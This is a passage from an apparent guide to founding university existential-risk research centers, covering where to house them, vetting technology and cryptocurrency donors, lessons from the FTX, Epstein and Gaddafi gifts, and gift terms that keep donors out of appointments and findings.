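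Proposals with higher scores for spanning distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after accounting for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. Reviewers were not necessarily unfair, since such proposals may be harder to write well. A center that plans to rely on research council grants should still plan for more rejections than a philosophy department would get. The result also supports the Oxford Martin School's policy of looking for ideas that the councils would turn down.

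Researchers at interdisciplinary centers may also appear less productive at first. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017) studied nearly 900 scientists at US research centers and their 32,000 articles. Those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations. This puts someone on a two-year contract at a disadvantage, because a panel can count papers immediately, while citations take years to accumulate.

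Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) found something similar about timing in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, which used 44,419 UK research council grants from 2006 to 2018. They matched researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact at first, which doesn't quite match Leahey's result on citations, but in the long run they won more grants and more money. Everyone in the data had won at least one grant, so the study leaves out people who gave up before winning one. The results are much more encouraging for a center that can keep its staff for ten years than for one that has to renew their contracts every three.

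The standard that a host uses can also change which researchers look good. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2012) compared three British units that study innovation with three leading business schools. The business schools came out ahead on a journal ranking that business schools use, but citations didn't support their lead. The top journals in that ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower ones, so researchers who worked across fields had fewer places to score well. This makes FHI's complaint about its faculty plausible, since philosophers who judged a good virologist by philosophy journals could underrate them in a similar way.

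None of these studies compares similar centers in different parts of a university. They show that interdisciplinary researchers face a penalty, mostly early on, but a founder has to guess how much of it a better placement would remove. Based on the FHI case, I think placement would have the largest effect on senior hires.

### Two American placements

Some centers avoid the problem by choosing a department that already values most of what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The center works on AI safety and is based in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Its researchers write papers for machine learning conferences, like others in the department, and the department can admit their doctoral students. The founding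 group also included Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, and computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. They joined as collaborators and kept their jobs elsewhere, so the engineering department did not have to appoint a cognitive scientist. This arrangement works well for professors who can give part of their time, but it is less useful to a young philosopher who needs a salary.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is in the university's School of Foreign Service. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, under Jason Matheny, who had run a US intelligence research agency. Many of its staff are analysts and data scientists who write reports for government, and a policy school is used to such staff and such reports. Government experience is an advantage there, whereas a philosophy panel might not know how to judge it. A center like this would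 probably find it harder to justify five years of work on the ethics of the far future, because officials want help with decisions they face now.

### Comparing the placements

A practical test is to list the first five people the center wants to hire and ask who would sit on each hiring panel and which department would want each person. If philosophers would gladly appoint four of the five, a philosophy faculty is a reasonable home and the fifth can be a collaborator. If the five come from four disciplines, a cross-faculty body is worth considerable extra coordination. In the table, FHI's experience directly supports the failure listed for a philosophy faculty. The failures listed for the other placements are those that each one's rules and incentives make most likely.

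| Placement | Example | Main strength | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy faculty | FHI | Standing among philosophers, and panels that can judge conceptual work | The center outgrows the discipline and can't appoint senior people from other fields |
| Department, with money from a cross-faculty school | FHI's early grants from the Oxford Martin School | Funds for ideas that research councils avoid | The money ends, and the department still controls the jobs |
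| Cross-faculty school as employer | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Mixed teams, and an office used to working with several departments | Staff depend on outside grants and short contracts |
| Umbrella institute | CSER in the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Shared teaching, and a director who can speak for several centers | A center's subject loses out to its neighbors' when posts are scarce |
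| Engineering department | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Technical students, and colleagues who value the same papers | Philosophers and social scientists remain visitors |
| Policy school | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Panels that value government experience and policy reports | Long-term questions give way to what officials need this year |

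## Getting a gift from a technology or cryptocurrency fortune accepted

A university has to accept a center's donations, whichever part of the university houses the center. Much of the money for existential-risk research comes from people who recently made fortunes in software or cryptocurrency. Jaan Tallinn made his partly from Skype, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Such donors may decide within days, but a university may need months to check who they are and how they made their money.

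### From first approach to signed agreement

Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), a center should consult the university's fundraisers before it approaches a donor, because another department or a college may be seeking a gift from the same person. If the donor's business or press coverage is controversial, the center must also wait for advice from the Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs. A director who has already discussed a gift informally with a cryptocurrency billionaire has probably skipped both steps.

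The fundraisers then decide whether the money is a gift. Under Cambridge's definition, an offer is not a donation if the donor wants intellectual property, exclusive access to results or control over appointments. The university would have to treat it as something else, such as sponsorship or a research contract. A gift for a specific project can go through the research office as a "donation for research". It then counts in the REF and may attract public money toward overheads, the indirect costs that many donors don't want to pay.

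The university then checks the donor. At Cambridge, heads of department do this themselves for gifts up to £100,000, and a central team does it for larger gifts. The department heads use a checklist that covers fraud, tax evasion, court cases, political ties and sanctions. It lists social media as an example of an industry with reputational risks, along with defence, gambling and palm oil. Under Cambridge's 2001 ethical guidelines, officials should focus on published evidence of wrongdoing and disregard "mere rumour" of crimes, but they can still consider a serious risk to the university's reputation.

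Oxford's guidelines, which Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* reproduces as they stood in 2020, require the university to refuse money if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is the proceeds of crime. Someone with a "tarnished" reputation can give if the behavior behind it has clearly ceased. Under the guidelines, a donor approved once is presumed acceptable for later gifts unless circumstances have changed. This helps a center with a regular donor, but the presumption may not hold for a cryptocurrency donor, whose fortune can change substantially between gifts.

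The size of the gift determines who decides:

| | Oxford | Cambridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller gifts | The university reviews gifts of £20,000 or more | The head of department can accept up to £100,000 |
| Larger gifts | A committee reviews gifts above £1 million | The Vice-Chancellor accepts gifts above £100,000, with a committee's advice from £4 million |
| Sensitive gifts | The committee reviews higher-risk gifts of any size | The committee advises on any gift likely to cause significant public interest |
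| Donors who want anonymity | A senior official must know who they are | The fundraising office must know who they are |

Cambridge adds up everything a donor gives or pledges to a department, so splitting a gift doesn't avoid the threshold. A flowchart in the university's procedures still shows an older £1 million threshold for committee review, so a center should ask which figure applies. According to the University of Cambridge's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs*, an external member normally chairs the committee's discussion of donations instead of the Vice-Chancellor, who receives its advice.

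The University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009) also requires the committee's chair to know who is behind a gift made through an intermediary, such as a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants). The committee declined 12% of potential donations in 2021/22, according to *Lack of transparency* in the student newspaper Cherwell. About 700 organizations can skip the review for amounts up to £5 million. A new donor is unlikely to be among them, but an established foundation might be, so it is worth asking whether a donor is exempt.

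Before signing, a Cambridge center also needs approval for any new posts and an agreement on what the university may do if only part of the money arrives. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024) rules out any gift with a condition that would compromise academic freedom.

A gift can also fail for reasons unrelated to the donor. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's pandemic forecasting project, wanted to expand it to warn countries about second waves. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered the money, but the grant was too bureaucratically difficult for Oxford to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. A center should therefore tell the university early who is giving a gift and how the center will spend it.

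### Refusing and returning gifts

English universities are charities, and charity law leans toward accepting donations. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, advises trustees in *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) to start from a position of accepting, then weigh the risks of accepting against the risks of refusing in terms of the charity's purposes. Trustees who refuse a gift because they dislike the donor's politics may be going against this advice. They have a better case for refusing if they can show that accepting the gift would cause other funders to leave.

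According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a charity must refuse or return some donations, including money from terrorism or money laundering and money the donor doesn't own. The last case matters when the donor runs a financial company, because customers' deposits don't belong to the company's owner.

Returning a gift is harder than refusing one. Pinsent Masons' *New guidance clarifies when UK universities must refuse donations* explains that a charity can generally spend money it has accepted only on its charitable purposes. Trustees need a legal power to return it, and the law firm doubts that the general powers the Charity Commission suggests are always enough. A university embarrassed by a donor may therefore remove the donor's name from a building but keep the money. However, many gift agreements contain clawback clauses, according to Birketts' *Donations to charities*, and these can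 oblige a university to repay.

Committees at Oxford and Cambridge can reconsider gifts. Oxford's guidelines allow this only on the basis of information that the university could not reasonably have known when it accepted the gift. The University of Leicester's *Philanthropic Gift Acceptance Policy* is broader and allows a review whenever circumstances change. Leicester can also put early payments in a separate account and block spending until the right person approves it, which is sensible when a donor sends cryptocurrency before the checks are finished.

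### Why young fortunes are harder to check

A founder may be a billionaire on paper but have little cash. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a large holding of an obscure cryptocurrency may be impossible to sell at its quoted price. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, Shiba Inu tokens with a market value of about $665 million. Selling that many tokens pushes the price down, so the institute could expect to raise less than $665 million.

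Prices also move quickly. Bitcoin traded near $69,000 at its peak in November 2021 and near $16,000 a year later. A donor can make a sincere pledge at the top of the market and, through no fault of their own, be unable to honor it within a year.

The origin of the money may be unclear too. A blockchain publicly records every transfer between wallets, but not who controls them. Someone who bought coins in 2012 on an exchange that has since closed may have no paperwork, even if the purchase was legal.

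The hardest problem is a donor whose crimes nobody has discovered yet. In January 2022 investors valued Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, at $32 billion. It had auditors and famous shareholders, and a search that spring for published evidence of wrongdoing would probably have cleared him. By the end of the year FTX was bankrupt and prosecutors had charged him with fraud. He is serving a 25-year sentence. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* reports that an appeal court upheld an order that he forfeit $11.02 billion, and that in September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review his case.

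More background checks would not have solved this. A university can protect itself better by asking which legal entity will pay, and whether the donor has already turned the wealth into cash and could pay the whole pledge upfront. A donor who has moved cash into an established foundation is much safer than one who plans to pay out of next year's profits.

### Taking a gift in cryptocurrency

Most universities avoid holding coins and use a specialist firm to convert them. The process usually goes like this:

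1. The donor proves their identity and explains how they got the coins. The university runs the same checks as for a cash gift of that size.
2. The firm traces the coins' history on the blockchain, looking for links to thefts, sanctioned wallets or services that disguise where coins came from.
3. The firm gives the donor an address, and the donor sends a small test payment and then the rest.
4. The firm sells the coins, normally at once, and pays the university in ordinary money after deducting its fee.

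In February 2021, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School announced a $5 million gift in bitcoin for a center on financial technology. The school did not name the donor publicly. NYDIG, a company that specializes in bitcoin, converted the gift to dollars. Bitcoin was trading at around $50,000 at the time. If the school had kept the bitcoin, it would have been worth about $1.6 million in November 2022 and about $10 million at the end of 2024. A center that needs the money for monthly salaries can't take that risk, though an endowment might reasonably do so.

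Cambridge generally sells shares and other financial instruments on receipt. UK taxpayers should check the tax position before sending cryptocurrency. Gift Aid, a government scheme that adds 25% to eligible donations, covers only gifts of money. Selling the coins and donating the cash could therefore bring the center more, although the donor may owe capital gains tax on the sale.

### The London School of Economics and Libya

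In 2009 the London School of Economics (LSE) accepted a £1.5 million pledge from a foundation run by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. Gaddafi, the son of Libya's dictator, had received an LSE doctorate the year before. The foundation was to pay for research on North Africa over five years. It had paid £300,000 when the Libyan uprising began in February 2011, and the LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned within weeks.

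Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, led an inquiry and published his findings that November. He found that the LSE had left the checks on the gift largely to David Held, the professor whose program stood to receive the money. The LSE's governing council had approved the gift without properly establishing where the foundation's money came from. Fred Halliday, the LSE's own expert on the Middle East, had objected in writing, but the council went ahead. Woolf recommended a code of ethics and a formal procedure for scrutinizing donations.

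His main lesson was that the person who benefits from a gift should not vet the donor. Cambridge now requires heads of department to declare a personal interest, such as a gift for their own research, and the university can then limit their part in the decision. It also refuses gifts from current students and their immediate families unless they were already donors. The rule on personal interests can be awkward for an existential-risk center, because the director often knows the donor better than anyone else at the university. The director should tell the people vetting the donor everything useful and then leave the decision to them.

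### MIT and Jeffrey Epstein

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) failed in a different way, since senior officials knew who the donor was. The law firm Goodwin Procter investigated for MIT and reported in January 2020 that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had made ten gifts totaling $850,000 between 2002 and 2017. All but $100,000 came after his 2008 conviction for soliciting a minor for prostitution.

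In 2012 Epstein sent two $50,000 gifts to support the physicist Seth Lloyd's work, apparently to test whether MIT would take his money. Three MIT vice presidents learned of his gifts to the university's Media Lab in 2013. MIT had no written policy on controversial donors, so they improvised one and allowed further gifts as long as they were small and unpublicized. They hoped to stop Epstein from using MIT to repair his reputation, but the secrecy also hid the arrangement from colleagues who might have objected.

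After the report, MIT adopted written principles and set up a committee to review difficult gifts, so that a few officials could no longer settle such cases privately. Applying written rules still takes good judgment. For example, Oxford's guidelines allow gifts from tarnished donors whose bad behavior has "clearly ceased", and in 2013 an official might have believed that Epstein's had.

The case also shows how long a donor can remain a problem. Harvard stopped taking Epstein's money after his 2008 conviction. In November 2025, Congress ordered the US Justice Department to release its Epstein files, and the department published millions of pages over the following months. That November, Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, also stepped back from teaching there after a congressional committee published his emails with Epstein. Gift committees review payments and may never hear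 about friendships that continue after a refusal.

### FTX and its grants

The FTX Future Fund, financed mostly by Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had committed $132 million in 262 grants and investments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports more than $13 million for projects linked to universities. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cambridge, Cornell, Princeton and Brown, had received awards of more than $100,000 each.

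FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a Cambridge PhD in the philosophy of computer science a month earlier, counting on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and he left on 1 February.

People who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate, which collects a failed company's assets for its creditors, recover some payments from the 90 days before the filing. It can sometimes go back two years for payments that brought the company nothing of equal value, as is typical of gifts. This can happen even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was nine months old when the company filed, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

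Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and US that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar projects, made the largest known repayment by groups close to this field. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university centers, announced that it had also returned all its FTX money. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, concerning $6.5 million it had received.

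The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto was returning its grant in full, while Western University and the University of Ottawa would not say what they planned to do.

Small recipients of FTX money mostly faced less risk of being sued. In a discussion under *Habryka's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed to a court filing in which the FTX estate's lawyers called it uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups that had received the money through Effective Ventures. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring claims. A later forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, warned that large grants outside the United States might still be at risk, though its author suspected that this risk was more hypothetical than real. One grantee in that discussion gave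 the whole grant to charity. A university can't do this as freely, because it has to use a research gift for research.

The FTX estate is still recovering money and paying creditors. A Delaware judge has allowed it to pursue $1.76 billion from the exchange Binance, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*. FTX (2026) scheduled its fifth payment to creditors, about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. Researchers whose grants never arrived are unlikely to benefit, because a promised gift gives them a much weaker claim than a customer's deposit would.

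FTX's collapse did not lead to a university inquiry like Woolf's. The practical lesson from the collapse, which finance officers already knew, is that universities should commit only money they have received.

### A $5 million pledge that stops in year two

Suppose a cryptocurrency founder pledges $5 million to a center, paid in installments of $1 million at the start of each year for five years. The pledge is worth roughly £3.8 million, so it would go to Oxford's committee automatically but fall just below Cambridge's threshold. Cambridge's committee would probably see it anyway because of the likely public interest.

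The center wants to hire six researchers, who together cost $1 million a year. The donor pays the first two instalments, then goes bankrupt halfway through the second year. Cambridge's procedures suggest three ways to handle a pledge paid in instalments. The department can wait for all the money before recruiting, offer renewable one-year contracts, or promise to cover any missing payments itself. The table compares versions of these with a fourth plan, in which each instalment pays for two people for three years. The figures exclude overheads and pay rises.

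| Hiring plan | Staff when the donor fails | Cash left | Pay still promised | Shortfall | Shortfall if the university repays $2m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six people on three-year contracts | 6 | $0.5m | $1.5m | $1m | $3m |
| Six people on one-year contracts | 6 | $0.5m | $0.5m | None | $2m |
| Two people on three-year contracts from each instalment | 4 | $1.33m | $1.33m | None | $2m |
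| Nobody until three instalments arrive | 0 | $2m | None | None | None |

Under the first plan, the department has to find $1 million or dismiss researchers halfway through their contracts. If the contracts allow three months' notice, dismissing all six researchers costs $250,000, which the center can pay from its remaining cash. The researchers lose the last fifteen months of their contracts, and any who moved countries for the job may also lose their visas.

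One-year contracts protect the department by moving the risk to the staff, and strong candidates may go elsewhere. Waiting is the safest plan financially, but after eighteen months the center would have done no research with the gift. For most centers the third plan looks best. The center starts with two researchers instead of six, but everyone it hires has a fully funded contract.

Every plan that involves hiring leaves a risk that the university will have to repay the gift. If the founder's company made the payments and went bankrupt in the United States, both instalments would fall within the two-year period, and the center would already have spent part of them. The university should decide in advance whether to pay such a claim from the center's budget, the department's budget or central funds. Payment from the founder's personal account may be safer than payment from the company, but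 not if the founder took the money from customers.

The pledge should also be in dollars or pounds. If the founder had promised 20 bitcoin a year when the price was $50,000, and the price then fell to $16,000, the second instalment would have been worth $320,000. That would have paid for fewer than two of the six researchers for a year, even though the founder had kept the promise.

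## Writing gift terms that keep donors out of appointments and findings

A donor who passes the university's checks can still influence research after the money arrives, even without control over appointments. Donors choose a topic when they choose what to fund. The gift agreement, the contract that fixes what the money is for, may give them seats on a committee that selects or assesses staff. Donors who pay in yearly installments may be able to stop paying. Researchers who expect to reapply for funding may avoid conclusions the donor would dislike, even if the donor never asks them to.

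This self-censorship is hard to study because nobody records the papers researchers decide not to write. The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Existential-risk research has no comparable test, and the best-known disputes over university gifts are mostly about appointments.

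### George Mason University and the Charles Koch Foundation

George Mason University, in Virginia, received close to $48 million between 2011 and 2014 from the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market economics. For years the university denied that this money restricted its academic independence. In 2018 a former student, Samantha Parsons, obtained some of the older agreements through a public records request.

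The agreements paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that a five-member committee chose each professor and that donors could name two of the five. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who fell short of the agreed standards.

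The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, said that donors had never controlled academic decisions, but he conceded that the agreements fell short of his standards for independence. According to FIRE's *Open records request reveals donor influence at George Mason University*, the foundation said that many universities offered donors such terms, that it could recommend candidates but not make the university hire them, and that it had since dropped the terms as unnecessary. FIRE, a free-speech group, discloses that it also takes Koch money.

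Two seats out of five give the donor more influence than the foundation's defense implies. The donor's nominees need only one more vote to appoint their candidate, while a candidate they oppose needs the votes of all three other members, who know that the donor is paying for the post.

Cabrera voided the one old agreement that was still active and ordered a review. The reviewers flagged 29 of 300 active agreements that funded faculty posts, according to Higher Ed Dive. They reported nothing "egregious", but *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), by the campaign group UnKoch My Campus, reproduces some of the clauses. One agreement put donors on the search committee for a post on Islam and globalization. Another let a foundation end its grant if a named program director left, and make payments conditional on its approval of his replacement. The group opposes the Koch Foundation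 and chose the worst examples, but it quoted the agreements directly.

One clause in the terms for a chair at the Mercatus Center set the aim of increasing public "acceptance" of free-market economics. Donors can legitimately choose a topic, but this clause also specified the conclusion. An existential-risk center could easily agree to similar terms. If a gift is for "raising awareness of the danger of human extinction from AI", a researcher who concludes that the danger is small has arguably misused the money. A gift for research on how likely AI is to cause human extinction avoids this problem.

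The review left out the Mercatus Center because it is legally separate from the university. A center with a paired nonprofit has the same gap, since the university's gift rules may not apply to money the nonprofit receives.

George Mason University's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, last revised in January 2025, is much stricter than the old agreements. The university refuses gifts that influence faculty selection, require a particular research result or give the donor influence over whether specific people keep their jobs. When its fundraising foundation accepts a gift with conditions on how the university uses the money, the university's acceptance of those conditions becomes a public record. But the policy doesn't cover grants, which have their own rules, so a center should check those too. Older agreements may stay secret, because the Virginia Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state's public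 records law doesn't apply to the foundation, a private body.

### Yale's unused clause

In 2006 Nicholas Brady, a former US treasury secretary, and the investor Charles Johnson gave Yale $17.5 million to endow its Grand Strategy program, a yearlong course on statecraft. The agreement provided for a "board of visitors" of five outsiders to advise on appointing the practitioners who taught alongside the academics, but nobody set up the board for fourteen years.

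In November 2020 Bryan Garsten, who taught in the program, published a newspaper article attacking Donald Trump. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement*, Brady complained about the article, began asking how the director, Beverly Gage, was running the program, and eventually invoked the clause. Yale created the board and accepted names the donors had proposed, including Henry Kissinger's. Gage resigned as director.

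Pericles Lewis, a Yale vice provost, told the Yale Daily News that the 2006 agreement legally obliged the university to create the board (*After donor pressure, Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director*). He denied any undue influence and said the donors had pressed for Kissinger but hadn't picked the others. But the newspaper reported that the donors had suggested several of the people Yale appointed. John Gaddis, a historian who co-founded the program, thought Yale could have told the donors that the faculty decides what to teach. Yale had refused a donor before, in 1995, when it returned $20 million to Lee Bass, who had wanted a say in appointments to a program on Western civilization.

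Yale's president, Peter Salovey, apologized to Gage, and a committee reviewed the university's gift policy. The committee didn't examine individual gifts, so it didn't rule on whether the donors had gone too far. Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols* reports the main result, a new clause for relevant agreements that gives faculty and staff, not donors, all decisions about how to use a gift.

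A director who takes over an endowed center should read the original gift agreement in the first week. Clauses that seem harmless can become important when the donor and the director disagree, and the best time to remove them is while everyone is still on good terms.

### A donor's inquiry in Toronto

A 2020 dispute over an appointment at the University of Toronto did not involve a gift clause. That summer, a hiring committee unanimously chose Valentina Azarova, an international lawyer whose research included work on Israel's occupation of the Palestinian Territories, to direct the law faculty's human rights program. David Spiro, a judge, alumnus and donor, told a university fundraiser that appointing her would be controversial and could damage the university's reputation. The committee's chair learned of his approach on 4 September, and the dean, Edward Iacobucci, ended Azarova's candidacy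 two days later.

The Canadian Association of University Teachers gives a detailed chronology (CAUT, 2020). When the chair asked whether Azarova's work on Israel had played a part, the dean reportedly answered that "it is an issue", but that he didn't need to address it because she lacked a work permit and had asked to work abroad for part of the summer. The dean later said that outside pressure had played no part.

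The university commissioned a review from Thomas Cromwell, a former Supreme Court judge. In a passage quoted by the University of Toronto, he wrote that he "would not draw the inference that external influence played any role". He attributed the decision to immigration and timing. Vincent Wong, a member of the hiring committee who had resigned from the program, told The Varsity (2021) that Cromwell had confused whether influence was the main factor with whether it was one of several. Cromwell's wording rules out influence even as one of several factors, so the disagreement is about whether to believe the dean.

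The teachers' association, CAUT, voted to censure the university in April 2021. In *CAUT Censure*, Hannah-Moffat and Regehr (2021), two of the university's vice-presidents, called the censure unwarranted. They admitted that information had passed from an alumnus to a member of the hiring committee, and that this was a serious breach of policy. CAUT reported that the university offered Azarova the job again that September and that she declined it.

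Even if Cromwell was right, the fundraiser's part in this caused the university a year of trouble. A gift agreement can't stop a donor from calling. The university needs a separate rule that fundraisers don't discuss candidates with donors or pass on donors' opinions, and that someone records any such attempt.

The post was also administrative, and the university stressed this in its replies. Existential-risk centers employ many people in operations, policy and outreach, who may not have the academic freedom that protects a professor. A center should find out which staff the host's academic freedom rules cover.

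### Payments that a donor can stop

In March 2018, shortly before the old agreements became public, George Mason signed a new one. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement* (2018) offered up to $5 million over seven years for three economics professors. It left their selection to the university's "sole discretion" and gave the foundation no seats on any committee.

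The university had to request the money again every year, however, and the agreement set no criteria for the foundation's approval. If the foundation had turned down the June 2021 request, the university would have received at most $1,666,800, a third of the total, and would have had up to three professors in jobs that could last for decades. Such terms give a department a reason to keep the donor happy, even though the donor has no formal say in hiring.

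Facebook's funding of an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich raised a similar concern. In January 2019, the company promised $7.5 million over five years (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). Critics immediately doubted that an institute with one corporate funder could be independent.

That July, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what the contract contained. The reply is in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The science ministry didn't have a copy of the contract, but said any influence by Facebook was impossible. It relied on the university's assurance that the money came without conditions, and noted that an independent international board would advise the institute.

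The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung later reported that the contract named the institute's head, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, and that replacing him required Facebook's consent. It also reported that Facebook could decide each year whether to continue paying. There is no public evidence that Facebook changed any of the institute's findings. But the ministry had vouched for a contract it hadn't read. Publishing the contract at the start would have settled most of the argument.

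A center that hires only as many people as each installment fully funds is protected if a donor takes offense or goes bankrupt.

### Nvidia's gift of computing power

AI companies now support safety research at several British universities. OpenAI's half share of an Oxford Martin School program is small beside the computing power, worth $250 million over five years, that the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, pledged in October 2026 for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) lists Imperial College London and a laboratory founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London among the recipients. Imperial had not said which projects would benefit. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the labs will get access to computers through British cloud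 companies rather than receive grant payments.

The gift could make university research more independent of AI companies in one respect. Academics can rarely afford large experiments on AI systems, so companies do most of the testing of their own products. With enough computing power, outsiders can check the companies' results.

A gift of computing power steers research more than cash does. It can be used for experiments on AI agents but not for salaries, and it's almost useless to a philosopher or a historian of nuclear war. A center that accepts it may start hiring people who can use it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It would profit if safety needed more computing, and it would lose sales if governments acted on research that favored limits on chips. None of the reports suggests that Nvidia has asked for a say in findings. Before accepting a share, a center should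 still find out who divides up the computing time, whether Nvidia or the cloud company can see its experiments, and whether either can cut off access halfway through a project.

### Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk"

Existential-risk research also depends heavily on donors who share its aims. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that the field's most influential work relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines hopes for radically enhanced humans with the moral view that the number of good lives in the far future matters most. Few people hold these views, so Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction without assuming them and to give the public more say in decisions about risk.

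In an accompanying post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some colleagues had warned them that they and their institutes could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticized leading figures. They said they didn't know whether the warnings were justified, but that a field where people have such fears is "neither free nor fair".

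William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, replied that he was sorry they had to worry about funding, and invited anyone who wanted to write a serious critique of the movement to ask him for money. Other commenters suggested that some reviewers had opposed the paper because they found its arguments weak. Both explanations could be true, since people easily see flaws in a paper that might cost them their grant. In 2022, members of the movement ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. This showed openness, but critics still relied on the same small group of donors.

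Cremer and Kemp named no funder that had threatened them. If their account is right, the pressure came from colleagues who were guessing what a funder would do. Better gift terms would not have helped, because the researchers were worried about the next grant. A funder can reduce this fear by paying for critics' work and by supporting a center for another year or two after deciding not to renew its grant. A center's best protection is a second large funder with different views, which is hard to find for research that few donors care about.

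Unrestricted money sharpens this trade-off. Open Philanthropy's large grants freed FHI from the side projects it had once taken on to pay the bills, but they also made one foundation's opinion matter much more. A director can check how dependent a center is by counting the posts it could still fund if its largest funder left.

### How far a host protects its researchers

Universities can protect researchers in ways that a small charity can't. Gage gave up the Grand Strategy program but kept her tenured chair, and Yale's faculty senate pressed for the changes that followed. The University of Toronto offered Azarova the job again after staff resigned and the association censured the university. A large university can also keep operating if one center loses its donor, whereas an independent institute might have to close.

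A researcher on a two-year contract gets much less of this protection than Gage did. University leaders also have their own reasons to please donors. AAUP's *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* reports that about 75% of Cabrera's salary came from the university's donor-funded foundation. Yale published Salovey's apology the day before it launched a fundraising campaign. If a center's donor might also pay for a new science building, the university has more to lose from a quarrel with the donor than the center does.

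A host university is therefore best able to protect a center from donor pressure when it doesn't need the donor's money. Written terms matter more when the donor is important to the whole university, because they let an administrator refuse a request by pointing to a contract the donor has already signed.

### Terms to ask for

Donors need to know that the center spent their money as agreed, so it is fair to give them an annual report and the right to stop payments after serious misuse. A donor who is backing a particular researcher may also want the right to withdraw if that person leaves. One compromise is to let the donor cancel funding for posts the center hasn't filled but require them to keep paying for those it has.

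| Subject | What the agreement should provide | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The gift funds research on a question, without requiring an answer | A researcher breaches the agreement by reaching the wrong conclusion |
| Appointments | The university selects, assesses and renews staff, and the donor nominates nobody to the panels | A donor with two of five seats needs only one more vote, as at George Mason |
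| Advisory boards | The university chooses the members, and any right to a board lapses if nobody uses it within three years | A donor revives an old clause during a dispute, as at Yale |
| Named staff | Payment doesn't depend on who directs the center | A donor can keep a director in place or veto a successor |
| Publication | Researchers publish without the donor's approval, though a company may get 30 days to identify its own confidential data | A sponsor delays or buries an unwelcome result |
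| Naming | The university can remove the donor's name without repaying the gift | A center keeps a disgraced donor's name because it can't afford to drop it |
| Early termination | The donor can stop only for listed breaches, after the center has had time to fix them, and still pays for filled posts | Staff avoid annoying a donor who approves each year's payment |
| Public disclosure | The university publishes the whole agreement and any later changes | Officials vouch for terms that nobody outside can check, as in Munich |

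If a donor will accept only one term, disclosure is the one to insist on, because a donor is less likely to ask for improper rights in a document that everyone can read. The request is also reasonable. After the George Mason dispute, the Koch Foundation changed its policy to make all its multi-year university agreements public, according to CBS News' *George Mason Tightens Donor Rules After Uproar Over Koch*.

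## Hiring, contracting and spending at university speed

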